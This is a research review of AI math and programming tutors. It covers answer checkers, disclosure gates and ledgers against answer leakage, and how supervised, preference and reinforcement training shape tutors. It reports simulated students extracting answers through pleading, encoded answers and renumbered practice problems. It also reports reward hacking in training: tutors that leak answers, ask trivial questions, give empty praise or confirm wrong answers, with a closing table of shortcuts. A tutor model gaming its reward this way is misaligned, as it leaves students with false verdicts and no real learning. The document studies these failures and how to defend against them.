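Computer algebra is the most dependable of these for school mathematics, but it has odd gaps. STACK advises against using its algebra test on decimals, because the test can fail to match 452 with 4.52 × 10². The test also can't establish that an expression of Cardano's, built from cube roots, equals 2. If a student calls the sides of the yard l and w, a separate test tries every way of matching the student's letters to the teacher's. But if the correct equation were x + 2y = 500, this test would wrongly accept 2x + y = 500 from a student who had mixed up the sides, unless the teacher set it to keep x and y fixed.

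Algebra software can also check an argument line by line. STACK's *Equivalence reasoning* describes a tool that puts a check mark between equivalent lines and a question mark where a line doesn't follow. If the fence student whose two mistakes cancel writes 2x + 2y = 490 and then 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, the tool will put a question mark at the second line. The tool can't check the mistaken step if the student explains it only in English.

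A tutor can judge a student's program by running it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor deployed for two university data structures courses. When the course enables it, the system runs a student's code against tests in an isolated environment, and the language model may only report the results. A test result always overrides the model's opinion of the code. The logic graph that Yasir and colleagues built serves the same purpose for proof steps in the problems it covers.

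Ordinary mathematical proofs are much harder to check because they must first be translated into a formal language. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. A language model translates each sentence of the student's proof into Lean, and the first line that Lean rejects counts as the student's error. With GPT-4o-mini as translator and a reference proof to consult, the system faithfully translated 57% of the steps in correct proofs, but only 18% of those proofs from start to finish. It succeeded on 30% of the incorrect proofs. The researchers wrote all the proofs themselves, and these were short and about whole numbers.

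A bad translation can make Lean reject a correct step, and the tutor will then tell the student it is wrong, although spot checks suggested this was uncommon. The opposite error is also possible, because in about half of the wrong translations the model had copied a step from the reference proof, which could turn a student's mistake into valid mathematics. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Patel and colleagues expect stronger models to translate better. Lean's result is certain only for the Lean proof, so a tutor should show the student how it interpreted a step before calling it wrong.

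Essays, designs and personal reflections have no exact checker. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) asked students in a course on AI how their beliefs had changed, a question with no reference answer. A second language model can judge how specific and well reasoned such answers are, but its verdict is a judgment rather than an exact check. Splitting the system into parts can still protect private material, but it doesn't make that judgment more accurate.

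### What the writing model needs to know

A model can't repeat an answer it was never given, so the simplest protection is to withhold the answer key from the model that writes to the student. Challen and Zilles built their examination system this way. A hidden evaluator model has the reference material and the marking criteria, follows the conversation and sends a second model, the interviewer, guidance on what to ask next. The interviewer receives only the conversation, a general description of the task and this guidance. Both models ran on GPT-5.2.

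The system passed 619 automated checks with simulated students before the course used it, including a search for leaked reference phrases, but a later test exposed a leak. The simulated student in that test knew all the material but shared it only when asked, one fact per question. As the evaluator tried to draw out more, it included terms from the reference material in its guidance, and the interviewer then used them in its questions. The system gave the student the top grade for ideas it had partly supplied. In the fence problem, the same thing would happen if the checker told the writing model to "ask whether they subtracted the 10 feet", because that note would contain the important part of the key even though the writing model didn't have the key itself.

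The grades were also unstable. Challen and Zilles had another model regrade the finished conversations, and it agreed exactly with the original grades only 35% of the time. Regrading with GPT-5.2 itself gave about the same agreement, so the choice of model wasn't the cause. The live evaluator built up its grade turn by turn and gave too much credit for points that the interviewer's detailed questions had drawn out. Challen and Zilles now plan to use the live grades only to steer the conversation and to take the final grade from a fresh reading of the whole transcript. A tutor could likewise record whether a correct equation came before or after its hints.

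Fixed labels are a safer way to pass instructions because they can't contain the answer. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) describes an earlier design in which ordinary code chooses the teaching move from the student's record. For feedback, the code picks "confirm", "nudge" or "remediate", and a language model puts the choice into words, with instructions not to change it. This makes the verdict an explicit decision, which most tutoring prompts don't do.

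In 2,400 simulated runs, this system always followed its teaching rules, such as requiring an attempt before a hint, because code enforced them. A single model followed them 62.4% of the time. The single model's simulated students gained more estimated mastery (0.70 against 0.40) after receiving many more hints. Kadir attributes the larger gain to over-assistance, but simulated students can't show which system would teach real students better.

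Labels can also give the writing model too little information. With only "wrong, nudge", the model can't direct its question to the right part of the equation. In the logic experiments by Yasir and colleagues, tutors with too little of the solution sometimes repeated the student's mistake, while a second model with the full solution made some good feedback worse. A reasonable compromise is for the label to include the part that needs attention, such as "the gated side", chosen from a list that a teacher has checked for leaks.

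### Limits that a student can't argue with

How much help a tutor gives should not depend on how persuasively a student asks. Pisan's tutor has a hint ladder with eight rungs, from encouragement up to a full solution. Before each reply, ordinary code sets the highest rung allowed. This limit is higher for students who have mastered less of the material, and it drops close to zero during an exam. The code reads the student's record but not the message, so pleading can't raise the limit.

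The separation isn't quite complete, because a small language model reads the student's message and checks, among other things, whether it contains code. If the message contains code, the tutor may describe an approach in words, even to a strong student. Pisan added this exception because honest students with a bug were getting too little help. A student could exploit it by pasting in any code, but would gain only a description in words.

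A policy also has to specify what the tutor does with its verdict on the student's work, and some hint rules prevent the tutor from giving one. The hint strategy in *AdaTutor* (2026) requires the tutor to reply with exactly one question of at most 20 words. The reply may not begin with praise or confirmation, or explicitly identify the learner's error. A tutor that follows these rules can't tell a student that 2x + 2y = 510 is right. The rules make sense for hints, so the developer should apply them only to hints and write a separate rule for the verdict.

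The policy and the gate also protect against different failures. In *EduGuard*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a programming tutor that chooses a teaching strategy, drafts a reply and compares each claim in the draft with course materials. When they removed the part that chose the strategy, leaks of full answers rose substantially. When they removed the claim checker, unsupported statements nearly doubled. The checker verifies what the tutor says about the course, but it can't determine whether the student's program works.

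### Five levels of disclosure

*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) gives the fullest account of a release gate. The system assigns each reply one of five *disclosure contracts*, which set how much of the solution the reply may contain. The examples here apply these contracts to the fence problem.

| Level | What the reply may do | Fence example |
|---|---|---|
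| A0 | Ask for the student's next step, with no numbers or procedure from the solution | "Which parts of the boundary need fencing?" |
| A1 | Point to a subgoal or distinction, without the decisive calculation | "How does the side with the gate differ from the one opposite?" |
| A2 | State a concept without applying it to the problem's quantities | "An opening in a boundary needs no fence." |
| A3 | Name a procedure and leave the student to carry it out | "Take the opening off the full perimeter." |
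| A4 | Give a worked answer, if somebody has authorised it | "2x + 2y − 10 = 500, because …" |

A student can unlock A4 only if a trusted record, such as a teacher's setting or an accessibility plan, authorises it for the current problem. The student's own claim to have permission is not enough. In 100 test cases, the gate accepted all 60 legitimate requests for answers, parallel examples or different notation, and rejected all 40 that relied on the user's word or on permission for another problem.

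The release rule combines up to two tests. A fixed program, C, looks for the answer, numbers derived on the way to it, equations, signs of encoded text and decisive operations. In the stricter of two modes, a language model, V, also reads the whole conversation alongside the reference solution. The rule is:

- Release the draft if C passes it and, in the stricter mode, V passes it too.
- Otherwise send the fallback text for the current contract.

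If V crashes or returns an error, the system treats that as a failure and sends the student the fallback. The fallback is fixed text for the contract, so the language model can't leak the answer in a second attempt. At A0, it might be "What do you think the next step should be?" The system records the draft, the result of each test and the final reply, so a developer can trace a leak to the part that let it through.

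### What the gate cost

Kadir tested the gate on 599 replies that Gemini 3.5 had already written, so only their treatment varied. Three Gemini models then judged whether each released reply leaked the answer, and scored its mathematics and helpfulness from 1 to 2. A "majority flag" means that at least two of the three models classified it as a leak.

| System | Replies replaced | Majority flags | Flags from any judge | Mathematics | Helpfulness |
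|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no gate | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict gate | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.62 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 3.5, fixed program plus verifier | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.66 | 1.38 |
| Rule-based scaffold, always A1 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 1.77 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 without the key, no gate | 0 | 19 | 143 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The strict gate removed every majority flag, but it replaced 97% of the replies with fallback text. A rule-based program that always produced an A1 scaffold also had no majority flags, and it scored higher for both mathematics and helpfulness. A designer who would accept the strict gate's losses could therefore do better by using this program instead of generating replies.

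Almost all the reduction came from the fixed program and its fallback. In the less strict version, these two alone cut the majority flags to 11. Adding the language-model verifier blocked only two more replies, and the count was then 14, too close to 11 for the difference to mean much.

The last row of the table suggests a less wasteful approach. An older model with a careful tutoring prompt and no answer key had only 19 majority flags and lost very little helpfulness. The comparison changes the model, the prompt and the key together, so it can't show which mattered. Still, a developer should find out how often the writing model leaks the answer without the key before adding a gate that discards most of its work.

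The gate did less damage in a harder test. Kadir set the plan in advance, recorded it with an outside timestamp, and ran 480 attacks on 40 new problems. Majority flags fell from 42 to 8, a drop of 7 percentage points (plausible range 2 to 13). The system used a fallback in 336 of 800 turns, and average helpfulness fell by 0.19. Seven of the eight remaining failures were leaks that the gate missed, and the eighth occurred after a fallback replaced a harmless draft.

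Four of the eight came from simulated students who narrowed down a number by repeatedly halving the range. A gate can't easily stop this by inspecting a single message, because "too high" is harmless on its own.

A fixed list of forbidden patterns also goes out of date quickly. Kadir adjusted the program's rules until they classified 200 test cases perfectly, but the same rules caught none of the leaks in 200 fresh cases with newly encoded answers. The language-model verifier caught 83% of those leaks, so it may be more useful against a student who asks for an encoded answer than it was on the 599 ordinary replies.

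### How many leaks the judges missed

All these counts depend on the three judging models, so Kadir had three people rate 240 replies from the harder test, half from before the gate and half from after it. Leaving out the few replies they couldn't settle by majority vote, the raters found leaks in 32 of 117 ungated replies and 16 of 119 released ones. The gate seems to have halved the leaks, but about 13% of released replies still leaked. All three raters also scored the released replies lower for helpfulness, by 0.5 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale.

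The ratings can also be used to check the panel of models, taking the human majority as correct. The panel flagged about five of the 48 leaks, a *sensitivity* (share of leaks flagged) of .104. It wrongly flagged about two of the 188 clean replies, a *specificity* (share of clean replies not flagged) of .989. Its flags were usually right, but a missing flag was little evidence that a reply was clean.

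The drop from 181 flags to 0 is therefore good evidence that the strict gate removed the most obvious leaks, but only weak evidence that it removed all of them. The human ratings aren't a firm standard either. Kadir added them after the main analysis, and agreement between pairs of raters ranged from poor to fairly good (kappa of 0.24 to 0.63). The models' judgments differed far more. After the gate, one model flagged 219 of the 480 attack conversations and another flagged none.

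### A record of what each student has been told

A gate that inspects only the current conversation can't account for what the tutor revealed in earlier ones. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) tested a *disclosure ledger*, a lasting record of what the tutor has revealed to each student about each problem. Before releasing a reply, the system computes which steps the student could now work out.

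In one of their examples, a bus drives for 3 hours at 54 km per hour and for another 2 hours at 41. Passengers pay 7 cents for each kilometre, and the student has to find the total fare. The solution has four steps:

| Step | Calculation | Method |
|---|---|---|
| First distance | 54 × 3 = 162 km | Multiplication |
| Second distance | 41 × 2 = 82 km | Multiplication |
| Total distance | 162 + 82 = 244 km | Addition |
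| Fare | 244 × 7 = 1,708 cents | Multiplication |

A step counts as derivable if the tutor has given its value, or if the tutor has shown its method in a worked solution and everything the step depends on is derivable. The system releases a reply only if the final answer isn't derivable and at most half of the steps the student hasn't yet solved alone are derivable.

Suppose a student asks for the first distance on Monday and the second on Tuesday. The replies make two of the four steps derivable, which is exactly the permitted half. If the system gave the total distance when the student asked for it on Wednesday, three steps would be derivable, so it withholds the number and asks a guiding question instead. Another student works out both distances alone and then asks for the total. This student has two steps left, and the reply would reveal only one of them, so the system allows it.

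The rule also catches a subtler request, in which a student asks for a full solution to a "practice" problem. In this problem, the bus travels at 72 km per hour for 2 hours and at 35 km per hour for 4, with a fare of 5 cents per km. The answer, 1,420 cents, and all the intermediate numbers differ from those in the homework, so a gate that searches for the homework's numbers would miss it. But the solution uses multiplication and addition in the same arrangement as the homework. The student could derive all four homework steps from it, so the system blocks it. To recognise the match, a language model reduces each problem to its sequence of operations, and the system compares the sequences.

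Muttineni and colleagues tried this with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, on 60 four-step problems. With a gate that reset each session, renumbered practice problems gave away the answer at a rate of 58% for Qwen and 100% for Phi, the same as with no gate. With the ledger, the rates fell to 8% and 18%, and scripted honest students still finished 98% of their problems.

The ledger did not further reduce leaks from questions split across sessions, because a gate that reset each session had already cut their rates to 0.06 and 0.07. In simulations with longer problems and twelve sessions, the ledger reduced such leaks from 33.8% to 24.6%. Most of the remaining leaks through practice problems occurred when the system failed to recognise two problems as the same, which happened for 18% of the pairs. When the small tutor models had to do this matching themselves, the leak rates were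 0.20 and 0.43.

The rule only roughly estimates what a student can derive. A student who has seen a multiplication may not know which numbers to multiply, while one who learned addition years ago can add two distances without a worked solution. A bigger objection is that the rule may block a good request. Many beginners learn a method by studying a solved problem with different numbers, and Pisan's hint ladder includes this as an ordinary form of help. The honest students in this test asked for hints and single steps but never for a practice solution, so the 98% doesn't measure how much the ledger would hinder a student who wanted one.

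The ledger credits a student with a step only after a correct submission, so it also needs a good checker. If the checker rejects a valid alternative, the student doesn't get credit for the step and may therefore get less help. A lucky guess, however, earns the same credit as sound work.

### When the gate deletes the verdict

Suppose a student submits 2x + 2y + 10 = 500 and the model drafts "Not quite. The gate needs no fence, so it should be minus 10." The system's answer gate should block this draft because it reveals the correction. But if the gate replaces the whole reply with "What do you think the next step should be?", it also removes the judgment that the equation is wrong, and the student may well conclude that it was right and move on.

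Kadir's fallback can't avoid this, because it depends on the contract and not on the attempt. The results don't show how often it happened, and not every draft would have contained a verdict. Each human rater marked the correctness question "not applicable" for 38 of the 120 released replies, which suggests that many fallbacks said little about the mathematics.

Rewriting a draft does less damage than replacing it, if the model is good enough. Zhao and colleagues found that a gate that rewrote leaking drafts sharply reduced leaks for most of their models, but they didn't check how it affected the verdicts. Pisan's gate comes closest to filtering only part of a draft. It replaces each block of solution code with a short line and keeps the surrounding text. For leaks in ordinary prose, a language model reads the draft and can trigger one rewrite. The system falls back on a fixed pointer only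 if the new draft still contains solution code.

Pisan counts an unnecessary rewrite as a failure, because students who get too many refusals will go back to an ordinary chatbot. At first, the gate required rewrites of 43% of replies to honest students, some for reasons unrelated to leaks. For example, the tutor was instructed to cite course material and invented citations when it found none. After several rounds of repairs, the gate required no rewrites for honest students, and no reply under pressure exceeded its limit. Real students would probably still trigger some failures, because each run had only about two dozen scripted turns and Pisan used the same scripts to repair the system.

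### Sending the verdict separately

A developer could have code display the checker's verdict, such as "Not right yet", on its own line and have the gate inspect only the hint below it, so that the gate could not remove the verdict. No published test seems to have compared this design with one in which the gate replaces whole replies, so the case for it is an inference from how the parts behave.

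Marking systems have long separated judging the work from guarding the answer. According to STACK's *Answer Tests*, each test returns true, false or fail, and holds its feedback text separately. A teacher can switch off the text without affecting the result. Similarly, in the proof reviewer that Chen and colleagues built, the model returns structured data, which the website turns into highlighted passages. A chat tutor could make the same separation with little extra programming.

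The main benefit is that a correct verdict still reaches the student when the hint is blocked for leaking the answer. The gate on hints could then be stricter, because a false alarm would remove only the hint, not the judgement of the student's work. The separate verdict line would also stay the same when a student pleaded. If the student insisted that, according to the notes, they should add the gate, the model might soften its tone, but it couldn't change "Not right yet" to "Correct".

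The verdict and the hint still have to agree. "Great, you've got it!" under "Not right yet" would confuse a student, so the gate should check the hint for contradictions as well as leaks. The fallback texts also need different versions for right and wrong attempts. After 2x + 2y = 510, a student should see "Can you explain where the 510 comes from?", not a question about the next step.

Always telling students whether their answer is right also makes it easier for them to find the solution by guessing, so the policy has to count each verdict as a disclosure and limit retries. Telling them where the mistake is reveals more, so that information should go in the hint, where the gate can inspect it.

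A verdict on its own line will look official even when the checker is wrong. That is acceptable when computer algebra checks a typed equation, but not when a language model judges a handwritten proof. If the algebra system can't determine whether an equation is correct, or the translation into Lean fails, the line should read "I couldn't check this". STACK's third result, "fail", is a useful precedent.

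## How can a tutor be trained to withhold and to judge correctly?

Unlike checkers and gates, training changes the replies that the language model itself tends to write, which matters most for work that no exact checker can judge. So far, training has clearly made some tutors leak less, but the evidence that it makes their verdicts more accurate is much weaker. The reward in the best-known experiment doesn't score verdicts. The rewards in two projects from 2026 do, but neither project tested that part of the reward on its own.

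### Three ways to change a model

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on example conversations so that it becomes more likely to reply as the example tutors did. The model imitates the tutors' faults as well as their tone. If they rarely told students that an attempt was wrong, the trained model will rarely do so either.

*Preference optimisation* trains the model on pairs of replies to the same student message, with one marked as better. The usual version, direct preference optimisation, takes the ratio of each reply's probability under the model to its probability under a frozen copy of the model. Training then increases this ratio for the better reply relative to the worse one. This works well when both replies sound plausible, but the model can only learn the differences used to choose between them.

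In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, often through a whole conversation with a simulated student. A program scores the result with a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write a perfect reply for the model to copy. But the model may learn anything that raises the reward, including tricks the designer didn't foresee.

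### Learning by imitation

Fine-tuning can improve a poor tutor, but the choice of starting model can matter more. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in solving problems, on 150,000 tutoring dialogues written by language models. Its score for giving feedback on KMP-Bench rose from 22.6% to 36.1%, but the general-purpose model of the same size scored 50.6% without this training.

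Imitating human tutors can also make a model worse at judging student work. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on messages from MathDial, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers tutored a simulated student. The share of replies that correctly identified the student's mistake fell from 70% to 23%. Many of the human messages only asked the student to try again, and the model learned to do the same. When they fine-tuned the same model on GPT-4o's replies instead, the share rose to 90%, although GPT-4o also judged the replies.

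Training on good examples doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on dialogues written by a much larger model, and the smaller model's accuracy score as a tutor dropped from 87.9 to 83.5 out of 100. Adak and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on tutoring dialogues made a model less factual and worse at reasoning. Fine-tuning seems to be a reasonable way to teach a model how tutors talk, but a developer should test again afterwards how well it judges student work.

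### Preferring replies that lead to a right answer

Scarlatos and colleagues then used preference optimisation to favour replies after which the student would probably get the next question right. For each student message, they collected candidate replies from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two smaller models, and scored each candidate:

score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here y is the probability, predicted by another model, that the student's next answer will be correct, and r is GPT-4o's rating of the reply's teaching quality. The rating took into account whether the reply was accurate, identified the mistake and withheld the final answer. The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives both parts equal weight, and formed a training pair whenever the scores of two candidate replies differed by more than 0.1.

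The trained model's replies had a predicted 65% chance of leading to a correct next answer, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's. It also pinpointed mistakes in 92% of replies, as often as GPT-4o did. But no real students took part, and most of the gain in predicted success came from asking easier questions.

In one example, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student mistakes the $60 she takes in per dozen for profit. The human tutor replied that it wasn't $60 profit, because the strawberries had cost her money, and told the student to try again. The trained model mentioned "a misunderstanding" and asked for $50 divided by 2. The predicted chance of success was 33% after the human reply and 84% after the model's, though a student can halve 50 without understanding profit. GPT-4o also rated the human reply 4 out of 10 and the model's reply 10, even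 though the human tutor said more plainly that the student was wrong.

Training that looks further ahead than the next answer should reward trivial questions less. Adak and colleagues describe one such method, from *Beyond Pedagogical Principles* (Xin Shi and colleagues, 2026). It bases preferences partly on simulated continuations of the conversation, so a reply also gets credit for its later effects. In the strawberry problem, a question about half of $50 would earn that credit only if it helped the student work out the profit.

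### A reward for solving and a penalty for leaking

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a tutor on whole conversations. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and Llama 3.1 8B played the student. The conversations covered 10,000 mathematics problems that the student model solved between 1% and 60% of the time without help. The student opened about half of the conversations with an attempt, and in the rest the tutor asked for one.

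After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem eight times with the conversation still in view. The share of correct answers is the solve rate, r_sol. A third model then judged the conversation four times, twice for leaks and twice for style. The value r_ped is 1 if every judgement was favourable and 0 otherwise. The reward is:

reward = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

The reward is the solve rate, minus λ if the judge rejects the conversation. For example, when the student gets six of the eight answers right and λ is 0.75, the reward is 0.75 if the judge accepts the conversation and zero if it doesn't. For each problem, the system ran eight conversations, compared each reward with the group's average, and made the tutor's replies from conversations that scored above it more likely. One training run cost about $400.

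The penalty λ sets how much student success the tutor should give up to avoid a leak. The next table shows results on 500 new problems. The last column gives the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, from a separate test of whether the model can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate | Conversations with a leak | Judging solutions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% | 0.63 |
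| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 36.0% | 0.27 |
| Preference optimisation | 16.4 | 35.6% | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | 0.65 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | – |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 0.64 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 0.67 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | – |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | – |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the answer in nine conversations out of ten. With λ at 0.75, it leaked the answer about a third as often as before training and helped the simulated student more than twice as much. The results don't change smoothly with λ, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings are probably due to chance. A tutor trained only to withhold can help students very little. When the researchers removed the solve rate from the reward, the leak rate fell to 3.4%, but the student improved by only 7.6 points.

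LearnLM, Google's tutoring model from the British school trial, may have been penalised too heavily in training for revealing answers, according to Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. LearnLM's developers combined all three methods. They reported in 2024 that they added tutoring conversations to Gemini's fine-tuning data and used human preferences between replies to build a reward for reinforcement learning. The training conversations began with different teaching instructions, so that LearnLM would learn to follow a teacher's instructions instead of one fixed style. Its low score here may therefore partly reflect the prompt, which told it never to reveal the answer.

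### What this reward leaves out

The reward doesn't score verdicts directly. The instructions for detecting leaks allow the tutor to confirm correct reasoning and correct mistakes, but they don't require the judge to check whether those confirmations and corrections are accurate. The style instructions cover problems such as long messages, a tutor who talks too much, and switching languages. A false verdict lowers the tutor's reward only if it makes the student's final answers worse.

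Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a conversation in which their trained tutor confirms a wrong answer. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9, and the student has to find what the result should have been. The original number is 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor told the student that the answer would have been 81, asked for the answer, and replied "Perfect, Sam!" when the student repeated 81. The paper presents this as an example of good guidance. The false answer probably led to a low solve rate, but no part of the reward marked the confirmation as the mistake.

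The last column of the table fits this account. Reinforcement learning barely changed how well the model judged solutions, as one would expect from a reward that doesn't depend on those judgments, whereas fine-tuning made them worse. But fine-tuning slightly improved the model's ability to locate a mistake (from 0.39 to 0.45), while reinforcement learning slightly reduced it.

### Three replies to one wrong attempt

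A small example shows how scoring the verdict would change what the tutor learns. A student submits x + 2y = 500 for the fence problem, and the tutor could reply in three ways:

- Reply A is "No, it should be 2x + 2y − 10 = 500."
- Reply B is "Great thinking about the gate! How much of that side still needs a fence?"
- Reply C is "That equation isn't right yet. How much of the gated side still needs a fence?"

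Suppose the simulated student solves the problem every time after A and 60% of the time after B or C. The reward is the solve rate, minus 0.75 for a leak. The last column adds 0.3 for a correct verdict.

| Reply | Solve rate | Leak | Verdict | Reward | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | Yes | Right | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | No | None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.6 | No | Right | 0.60 | 0.90 |

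Under the original reward, B and C tie, so training doesn't favor telling the student that the equation is wrong over empty praise. Both replies also beat the average of 0.48, so training makes empty praise more likely. The bonus raises the average to 0.68, which is above B's reward, so only C becomes more likely. Reply A, which leaks the solution, also earns the bonus and stays 0.35 behind C. But a bonus larger than 0.35 would put A ahead of B, so a tutor that hadn't yet learned to write replies like C might start to leak.

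The original reward is even less helpful when the student is right. If the student submits 2x + 2y = 510, the tutor could reply, "Not quite. Put the gate on the left-hand side." The student then rewrites the equation as 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 and solves the problem every time. If the judge detects no leak, the tutor earns the maximum reward of 1.0 even though it rejected correct work.

### Rewards that score the verdict

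In *The Assistance Dilemma* (October 2026), Macina, Kapur and Sachan introduced a reward that penalises false verdicts and changed how they measured learning. After the conversation, the simulated student gets a new problem with the same structure, and the system replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)". An answer that the tutor gave away is then much less useful, because the student can consult only its own messages.

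The main part of the reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) ÷ (1 − solve rate before)

A student whose solve rate rises from 25% to 40% has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 0.2. If the solve rate falls, the reward is the drop itself, without the division.

The tutor receives this reward only if the conversation passes two checks by a language model. The tutor fails one check if it gives away the solution, even by asking a question that contains the key step. It fails the other if it calls a correct step wrong, confirms a wrong step, states anything else that is false, or leaves a student's error uncorrected at the end. A tutor that fails either check gets −0.2, however much the student improved.

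When Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model without the checks, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with them. The student's gain was almost the same (0.23 and 0.25), so the new test alone did little to discourage the tutor from giving away solutions. The checks also raised an independent judge's rating of the tutor's factual correctness from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5. But the researchers removed both checks together, in a single training run, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the check on verdicts contributed.

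The trained models did about as well as before on separate tests of diagnosing mistakes, so this reward seems to have preserved their ability to judge student work without improving it. The reward also didn't always reduce leaks. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training.

Macina and colleagues also retested TutorRL-7B, from the earlier experiment, with their stricter definition of a leak. With a student that was only trying to learn, it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it was trained from. It leaked just as often to the student trained to extract answers. Much of the improvement that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured evidently depended on how they defined a leak.

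The check on verdicts still has a gap, because the tutor passes if it either points out an error or gets the student to correct it. Reply B could therefore pass, and tie with C again, whenever its question leads the student to correct the equation, even though the student is never told it was wrong. The check also doesn't require the tutor to confirm correct work. A developer who wants a plain verdict on every attempt has to include that requirement in the reward.

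Training increased requests for students to justify an answer from 9% to 22% of the largest model's teaching moves, even though the reward didn't explicitly include them. These requests are useful because they can reveal faulty reasoning behind a right answer. But the model stopped asking students to work alone, probably because each training conversation covered only one problem and the benefits of independence had no time to appear.

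*PEARL* scores each conversation on eight qualities, including leak control and accuracy, which covers the accuracy of the tutor's feedback to the student. On the project's own scoring model, accuracy recovered from 83.5 after fine-tuning to 94.0 after reinforcement learning. An independent judge's accuracy scores rose less, from 85.7 for the original model to 88.6 for the trained tutor, while its leak control scores rose from 41.1 to 76.5. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original model but preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor.

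Chang and colleagues put the eight scores on a common scale and average them, so accuracy counts for only an eighth of the total. Suppose one conversation is one standard deviation below its group's average for accuracy and one above it for each of the other seven scores. Its overall score is (7 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.75, so training makes its replies more likely, including any false verdicts. A pass-or-fail check on accuracy prevents the other scores from making up for such errors. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) trains a medical tutor with a similar check, which gives a large negative reward to any reply that fails to correct clinically unsafe reasoning, however pleasant the reply sounds.

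### Where the right verdicts come from

To reward a tutor for right verdicts, developers need student attempts labelled as correct or incorrect. The most dependable labels come from exact checkers such as computer algebra systems. Developers can also plant an error in a correct solution, which gives a known label for very little work. Planted errors look tidier than real ones, so the tutor also needs real student attempts labelled by teachers.

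Language models are the cheapest but riskiest source of labels. Chang and colleagues trained their scoring model on 803,000 examples labelled by Gemini 3 Pro, and they warn that it may have inherited Gemini's biases. Macina and colleagues take a majority of three votes from one model, which reduces random errors but not errors the model makes every time. In the logic study, GPT-4.1 accepted 29% of wrong steps, so a tutor trained on its labels would have been rewarded for accepting them too.

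*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) shows how a lenient judge can spoil training. In its experiment on short factual questions, a model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know". With an accurate judge, answering should therefore earn more than "I don't know" only when the model is right more than half the time. But one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer every question.

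With good labels, the same kind of reward could teach a tutor to admit doubt. Suppose a right verdict scores 0.3, a wrong one scores −0.9 and "I can't tell" scores 0. If the tutor has an 80% chance of being right, a verdict scores 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.06 on average, so the tutor should give one. At 70%, the average is −0.06, so admitting doubt is better. The break-even point is 75%, and the developer can move it by changing the penalty.

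The system also has to identify the tutor's verdict. If the tutor puts its verdict on a separate line, code can compare that line with the label. Otherwise, a language model can classify the reply as "right", "wrong" or "no verdict". This is much easier than judging the mathematics, so a developer can use code for the label and a language model only to classify the reply.

### Which attempts the training data need

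If the student attempts in the training data are too simple, a tutor can get every verdict right without learning to judge the work. Suppose the data contain 40 equations identical to the reference solution and 60 wrong ones. A tutor that only checks for a match gets all 100 right. If the developer adds 20 valid alternatives and 10 matching equations with faulty explanations, the same shortcut gets only 100 of 130 right, and the tutor has to examine the work to score higher.

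Right answers with faulty reasoning need two labels, one for the answer and one for the explanation. The fence student whose two mistakes cancel has the right equation but the wrong explanation. If that response were simply labeled "wrong", training would penalize the tutor for confirming a correct equation. Such cases made up only about 2% of the real responses in the Eedi data, so a developer has to collect them deliberately. But if they are too common in training, the tutor may start to flag sound explanations as well.

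Existing training conversations often have an unbalanced mix of correct and wrong student work. Every MathDial conversation begins with a wrong solution, so a tutor that opens by announcing a mistake is always right. By contrast, in a sample of 500 dialogues with Chang and colleagues' simulated students, 66% of the student turns were correct attempts, 25% were partly correct and only 4.5% were wrong. A tutor trained with these students gets much more practice confirming work than rejecting it.

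### How tutors game the reward

Any reward can have a shortcut. The table lists the likely ones for the rewards above, with a possible defence against each.

| What earns the reward | How the tutor can cheat | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The student solves the same problem | State the answer | Test on a new problem and penalise leaks |
| The student's next answer is right | Ask something trivial | Score the whole conversation |
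| The student's own notes help on a new problem | Dictate the notes | Fail conversations with dictated text |
| Nothing leaks | Write almost nothing | Also reward the student's progress |
| The verdict is right | Give the commonest verdict every time | Balance right and wrong attempts |
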